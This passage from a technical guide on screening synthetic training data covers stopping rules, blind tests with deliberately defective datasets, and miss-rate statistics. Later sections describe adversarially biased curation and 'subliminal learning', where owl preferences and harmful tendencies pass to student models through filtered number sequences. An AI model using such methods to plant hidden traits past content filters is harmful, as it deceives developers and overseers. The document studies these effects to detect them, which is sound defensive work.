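Nearly half of the high-quality part and about a third of the full dataset are synthetic. The high-quality part is the obvious choice for a training run of 1 trillion tokens, but a run of 15 trillion would need about 14 passes over it. Su and colleagues cite earlier work that found diminishing returns after about four passes.

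They trained another model on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from a weighted version of the full dataset. It averaged 64.7, compared with 64.2 for Llama 3.1 8B, which was also trained on 15 trillion tokens. The two models differ in much more than their web filters, so the result shows that the full dataset supports a long run, but not that the high-quality part alone would have done worse.

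Su and colleagues also used training runs to correct their quality scores. They sorted documents into 20 groups by the highest rank that any of three classifiers gave them. For each group, they took a model that had completed 70% of its training and trained it on another 50 billion tokens, 34% of them from that group. They used the results on nine tasks to assign each group to one of five quality tiers. This takes much less compute than training from scratch, but it measures what a group adds near the end of training, when repetitive data has little time to limit the model.

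Mohri and colleagues go furthest, claiming that leaving the data unfiltered works best once computing power is large enough. A series of training runs using only tiny student models would have missed the reversal they found, which appeared only in larger ones.

When students with 1 billion parameters were trained on either raw text or a version that kept 13% of it, the raw text eventually took the lead, but later when there was more text. This happened after roughly one pass through a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion, and ten passes through 10 billion. A 15-fold larger pool therefore required about 150 times as much training before the raw text took the lead. For students with 80 million parameters, the raw text won on the smallest pool but never on the largest.

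To test how much a shortage of filtered text contributed to the result, the researchers gave students about ten times as much text from the strictest filter. Students given the raw pool still did better with enough training, so the discarded pages must have contained something useful.

Mohri and colleagues estimated when raw text would produce the better model on a full web pool by extrapolating from pools of at most 10 billion tokens, and they tested only dense models without later fine-tuning. They also expect wrong information to do lasting harm if it looks like good text, such as many pages that name Copenhagen as the capital of France. When they checked web pages on four academic subjects, they found that far more supported the right answers than contradicted them.

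That condition may fail for synthetic data, since a generator can repeat the same fluent mistake thousands of times. The researchers suggest that adding synthetic text might only delay the point where raw text works better, or that synthetic text might be strictly better than low-quality web pages if those pages mainly act as a kind of regularisation. Their experiments don't show which is true.

### Deciding whether to proceed, extend or stop

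The decision should depend on the predicted loss at the planned length of training. Let Δ be the predicted loss with the best real text minus that with the candidate, so a positive Δ favours the candidate. Let s be the standard error of Δ.

| Decision | Condition |
|---|---|
| Proceed | Δ is above 2s on several held-out human texts, and dissimilar tasks agree |
| Stop | Δ is below −2s on those texts |
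| Extend the ladder | Anything else, including a value of r that changes from step to step |

If a candidate beats real text but not the random selection, the data passes the test without its filter, so the developer can skip filtering. Predictions also become less reliable the further they extend beyond the test runs. The curves in *Small-Scale Experiments* stayed accurate for about one order of magnitude beyond the largest student used to fit them. If the planned run is much more than ten times as long as the longest test, an intermediate test is usually worth running.

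In the worked example, suppose that the developer plans to train on 256 billion tokens and that each measured loss has a random error of 0.01. Extrapolating from the runs at 1, 4 and 16 billion tokens, the developer predicts that real data will give a loss 0.09 lower than synthetic data, with a standard error of about 0.06. Synthetic data has had the lower loss in every run so far, but the prediction is too uncertain to decide between the datasets, so the developer trains on 64 billion tokens of each. This leaves the prediction unchanged but cuts its standard error to about 0.04, and under the rule, the developer then stops. If the planned run were only 16 billion tokens, the same synthetic dataset would have been the right choice.

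Two standard errors is a convention, and a developer facing a very expensive run might demand three. Stopping rules out only the mixture that the ladder tested. The same synthetic text might still help at a smaller share, with more real text to supply what it lacks, but the developer would need to test that mixture with a separate ladder.

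## How can the checks be tested with data whose limits are known?

A developer can test the checks directly by making some datasets with a known defect, mixing them with the ordinary candidates, and having a screening team judge them all without knowing which are which. Screening only ordinary candidates reveals little about whether the checks work. If the developer rejects three of ten, nobody trains a large model on those three to find out whether they were bad, and if one of the other seven gives disappointing results, something other than the dataset may be the cause.

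Godey and colleagues did this with single documents by hiding benchmark questions in a web corpus. The classifiers that made training more efficient generally also ranked the hidden questions higher. This tradeoff would have been hard to see without known items to track.

For whole datasets, the defective sets should match the ordinary ones in size and format, or the team may recognise them by those differences instead of their defects. The team should set its cutoffs before it sees the data. If it adjusts them afterwards, it needs fresh test cases to measure how well the new cutoffs work.

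### Making a dataset with a known defect

The simplest method is to take a sound process and restrict one thing.

| Restriction | What stays the same | Checks that should react |
|---|---|---|
| Few topics | Generator, prompts, number of texts | Topic shares, Vendi score |
| Low sampling temperature | Generator, prompts, number of answers | Repeated openings, variety of wording |
| Few source documents, each rephrased many times | Generator, prompts, number of texts | Search for rare names and terms |

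Shuffling the tokens in a known share of documents, as in the experiment described earlier, instead tests whether a check notices broken text.

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) built subsets of about 200,000 stories, with 5, 14 or 48 topics, from SimpleStories, a collection of 2 million short stories that GPT-4o-mini wrote. Running the checks on a graded series like this can show how severe a defect must be before they detect it. The topic labels may overstate the variety, though, since the five topics include both "treasure hunts" and "hidden treasures".

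In *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data*, Chen, Waheed and colleagues (2024) tested the checks on datasets with known differences. They had GPT-4o write 10, 20 or 30 textbook-style passages on each of 100,000 or 300,000 topics. Common measures, such as the share of distinct word sequences, barely differed between the datasets. With a standard clustering method, the data with 300,000 topics even scored as less varied than the data with 100,000.

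The researchers' own measure of variety did better. A language model repeatedly sorts ten random texts into groups, and each round's score is the number of groups divided by the average group size. Five pairs score 5/2 = 2.5, while ten unrelated texts score 10/1 = 10. Scores were generally higher for the data with more topics, and they correlated with the benchmark results of student models with 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters.

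It is less clear why the measure worked. If the researchers drew the 100,000 topics at random, ten random texts would include two on the same topic only about once in 2,400 rounds, so the measure can hardly have detected repeated topics. A check can pass a test case for a reason that doesn't carry over to other data. Repetition may also have affected the student results, because the researchers repeated the smallest dataset about eight times as often as the largest to give both the same weight in training.

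A developer can reduce the number of source documents by making a small change to a published experiment. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* kept the real documents fixed and varied how many times a generator rephrased each one. A developer could instead keep the total number of rephrased pages fixed, and compare a million pages rephrased once with 10,000 pages rephrased a hundred times. The second dataset can look just as polished, but it draws on a hundredth of the sources.

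### Confirming that the defect limits the student

A restriction expected to harm the student may have little effect. In *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) sampled 50,000 maths answers from one generator at a temperature of 0.6 and another 50,000 at 1.0. A 4-billion-parameter student had a lower training loss on the low-temperature answers, but it scored 1.4 points lower on the AIME 2024 competition test and 4.2 points lower on AIME 2025 than when trained on the high-temperature answers. Each test has 30 questions, so the gap is less than half a question on AIME 2024 and a little over one question on AIME 2025. *BARE* (2025) tried several temperatures on other tasks and found that the gains in student accuracy were generally small compared with those from its own method.

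Low-temperature data therefore can't count as defective until a training run confirms that it limits the student. The developer can train the same student on the restricted dataset and on its unrestricted counterpart, using the ladder of runs from the previous section. If the student trained on the restricted dataset does no worse at the planned length of training, that dataset belongs with the sound ones. If it were labeled defective, a check that correctly passed it would be scored as wrong.

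When the screening procedure includes small runs, the confirming runs have to be longer, since the screening might miss a ceiling that appears only later. Shorter runs are enough to confirm severe defects. In the earlier theory of missing items, with β = 1.5, a dataset that covers 10,000 items reaches its floor at around a million examples, while one that covers 100 items reaches it at around a thousand. But severe defects are also easier to spot, so a test that uses only these will make the checks look better than they are.

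### What catching all 20 would show

Suppose that the team catches all 20 defective datasets. If the true miss rate is m, the probability of this result is (1 − m)²⁰. The highest miss rate that still gives it a 5% chance is

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

So the checks could still miss about 14% of such datasets. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the general formula, 1 − α^(1/n), for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. They warn against concluding from such a trial that a treatment is harmless.

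| Defective datasets | Missed | Upper limit on the miss rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 20 | 1 | 22% |
| 20 | 2 | 28% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |

The usual textbook interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, doesn't work when a check misses nothing. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval contains only a miss rate of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests. If a check catches 20 out of 20, the two-sided 95% Wilson interval for its miss rate is 0 to 16%.

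These limits assume that the datasets are independent. If the 20 datasets consist of four near-identical versions of each of five defects, and the checks catch either all four versions or none, the team has effectively run only five tests. The upper limit is then 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%.

### Counting false alarms

A team that rejected everything would also catch all 20, so the blind batch also needs datasets that training runs have confirmed are sound. Some of these should look odd, like the tables and untidy maths problems that Niklaus and colleagues used to train good student models. If all the sound datasets are tidy prose, the test will underestimate how often the checks reject useful data.

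Even a modest false-alarm rate matters when most candidate datasets are sound. Suppose 10 of 100 candidates are defective, and the checks miss 10% of defective datasets and reject 10% of sound ones. They reject 9 defective datasets and 9 sound ones, so half of the rejections are mistakes. The screening is still useful, because only 1 of the 82 accepted datasets is defective.

Both rates are needed to choose a cutoff. If π is the share of defective candidates, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, the expected cost per candidate is

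π·m·(cost of a miss) + (1 − π)·f·(cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a strict cutoff has a miss rate of m = 5% and a false-alarm rate of f = 30%, while a lenient one has m = 20% and f = 5%. With π = 10%, the strict cutoff has the lower expected loss if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm (0.37 against 0.45, counting one false alarm as 1). If a miss is only ten times as bad, the lenient cutoff has the lower expected loss (0.25 against 0.32).

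### When the person choosing the data is biased

Defects can also be deliberate. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, extend the theory of Ferbach and colleagues, in which judges pick a model's best outputs and the next model trains on the picks. In the extended theory, a share φ of the picks comes from people who follow a different reward b instead of the true reward r. If the judges choose among very many outputs, the theory implies that the average of e^r changes in each round by

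(1 − φ)·Var(e^r)/E[e^r] + φ·Cov(e^r, e^b)/E[e^b]

The first term comes from the honest picks and is never negative. The sign of the second depends on whether the biased judges tend to like what honest judges like. If they do, the true reward keeps rising despite their bias, but Wei and Zhang can no longer guarantee that it rises if they tend to like the opposite.

An invented example shows what can happen without that guarantee. A model's outputs start out half in style A and half in style B. Honest judges prefer A in 75% of pairs, and biased judges prefer B in 75%. If fewer than a quarter of the picks are biased, they have no lasting effect, and all outputs end up in style A. If 40% are biased, style B settles permanently at 30% of outputs. If more than 75% are biased, all outputs end up in style B.

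Wei and Zhang also ran the loop with an image generator and simulated users who liked aeroplanes most and trucks least. The average reward rose over the rounds when the users' choices were honest, but fell when a fifth of the preference labels were deliberately misleading. Adding real photographs brought the mix of subjects closer to the mix in the photographs, but not closer to what the users wanted.

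Image quality did not noticeably decline, so a scorer grading pictures one at a time would probably have found little wrong. Counting the pictures of each subject would have revealed the shift. But honest selection also narrowed the mix of subjects, towards aeroplanes, so counting alone isn't enough to tell sabotage from an ordinary preference.

The bias can also arise without malice. Ferbach and colleagues point out that the people who rated one public collection of synthetic images came mostly from Western, educated and wealthy societies.

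### Traits that pass through content filters

Some differences between datasets are invisible to a reader. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a model to love owls, had it write number sequences, and removed any output that referred to the trait. Gisler, He and Qiu report in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) that student models trained on these numbers chose the owl as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Models with harmful tendencies passed them on in the same way.

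Datasets that pass a preference to the student make good test cases for any check that relies on reading the text, although an inherited preference is not a ceiling. Gisler and colleagues made a stricter version by having GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals. One judge discarded unfaithful paraphrases, and a second judge rejected only about 2% of those it rechecked. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 19 points, and it rose almost as much when the sentences insulted dolphins. However, the effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested.

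The effect also varies between student models. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed it in a Qwen model but found almost none in Ministral 8B. They also trained a simple classifier to tell whether number sequences came from a generator with a preference for pandas or an ordinary one. Given a random sequence from each, it ranked the two correctly 53% of the time, against 50% for guessing. That is too inaccurate to filter individual sequences, although a difference this small could still be detectable over many thousands of them.

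Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found it only with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the whole model. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student model named the wolf in 50% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as its training, but in 13% when the test used no system prompt. A test for inherited traits therefore has to cover the prompts used in training.

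Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did observe the effect when they trained all of a small model's parameters. They also varied how closely related the generator and student were. The table shows how many students acquired a stronger preference than every comparison student, and the median gain among those students.

| Generator and student | Students above every comparison student | Median gain, percentage points |
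|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Using a generator unrelated to the student therefore greatly reduces the risk but does not remove it. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that a trait that reaches the first student fades only slowly over repeated rounds of training.

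### Independent checks, records and withheld tests

Judge models can give higher scores to a familiar style, so at least one check should be independent of the generator's model family. This could be a count that uses no language model, or a judge trained on different data.

Knowing which model wrote the data also strengthens other checks. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) examined datasets with hidden biases towards subjects such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom. They averaged the embeddings of a dataset's answers, subtracted the embeddings of unbiased models' answers to the same prompts, and listed the 20 terms closest to the result.

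| Source of the unbiased answers | Biases found | Biases wrongly attributed |
|---|---|---|
| An unbiased copy of the generator | 97% | 7% |
| Other models, with the generator unknown | 57% | 11% |

Much of the difference comes from the generator's style, because only a copy of the same model can cancel it out. Each row shows the best of several variants, so performance on new data may be lower. The last column counts wrong subjects, not sound datasets rejected by mistake, so it doesn't give the false-alarm rate a developer needs for screening.

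A provenance record makes the stronger comparison possible. It should list the exact generator and any fine-tuning, the prompts (including hidden system prompts), the sampling settings, the source documents, and what each filter removed. Gisler and colleagues suggest that tracking provenance and testing the generator directly may work where content filters fail, but they didn't test either method. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives some support for examining the generator. In that study, removing a single direction from the generator's internal state while it wrote the data eliminated nearly all of the effect.

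However, testing the generator's behaviour may not be enough. Tang and colleagues used synthetic documents to teach generators a preference, varying only where it appeared in each document. Generators trained with the preference at the start were about as biased as those trained with it at the end, but they passed on much less of the bias. A useful record therefore also covers the generator's training data, which developers who use another company's model usually can't obtain.

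Finally, developers should keep some tests out of the pipeline, because any test that guides the choice of data becomes a target, just as a quality score does. The generator may have seen public benchmarks in training, so newly written questions and unpublished human text are safer, provided that the developer rarely uses them and doesn't adjust the data to the results.

### Defects that nobody thought to include

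A miss rate measured on data with restricted topics and low sampling temperatures applies only to those limits. It doesn't show how often the checks would miss a plausible chemistry error that a generator repeats, or a hidden trait that no reader could notice. It may not even apply to a different student model, as the contrast between Qwen and Ministral suggests.

A developer can get some idea of how well the checks catch unfamiliar defects by leaving one kind of defect out when setting the cutoffs. For example, the developer might set them using datasets with few topics or a low temperature, then test the checks on datasets made from too few source documents. If the checks catch 19 of 20 familiar cases but only 11 of 20 unfamiliar ones, the lower figure is the better guide to how they will perform on data from a new generator. Even that figure may be too optimistic, because the developer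 had to think of the defect in order to create it.
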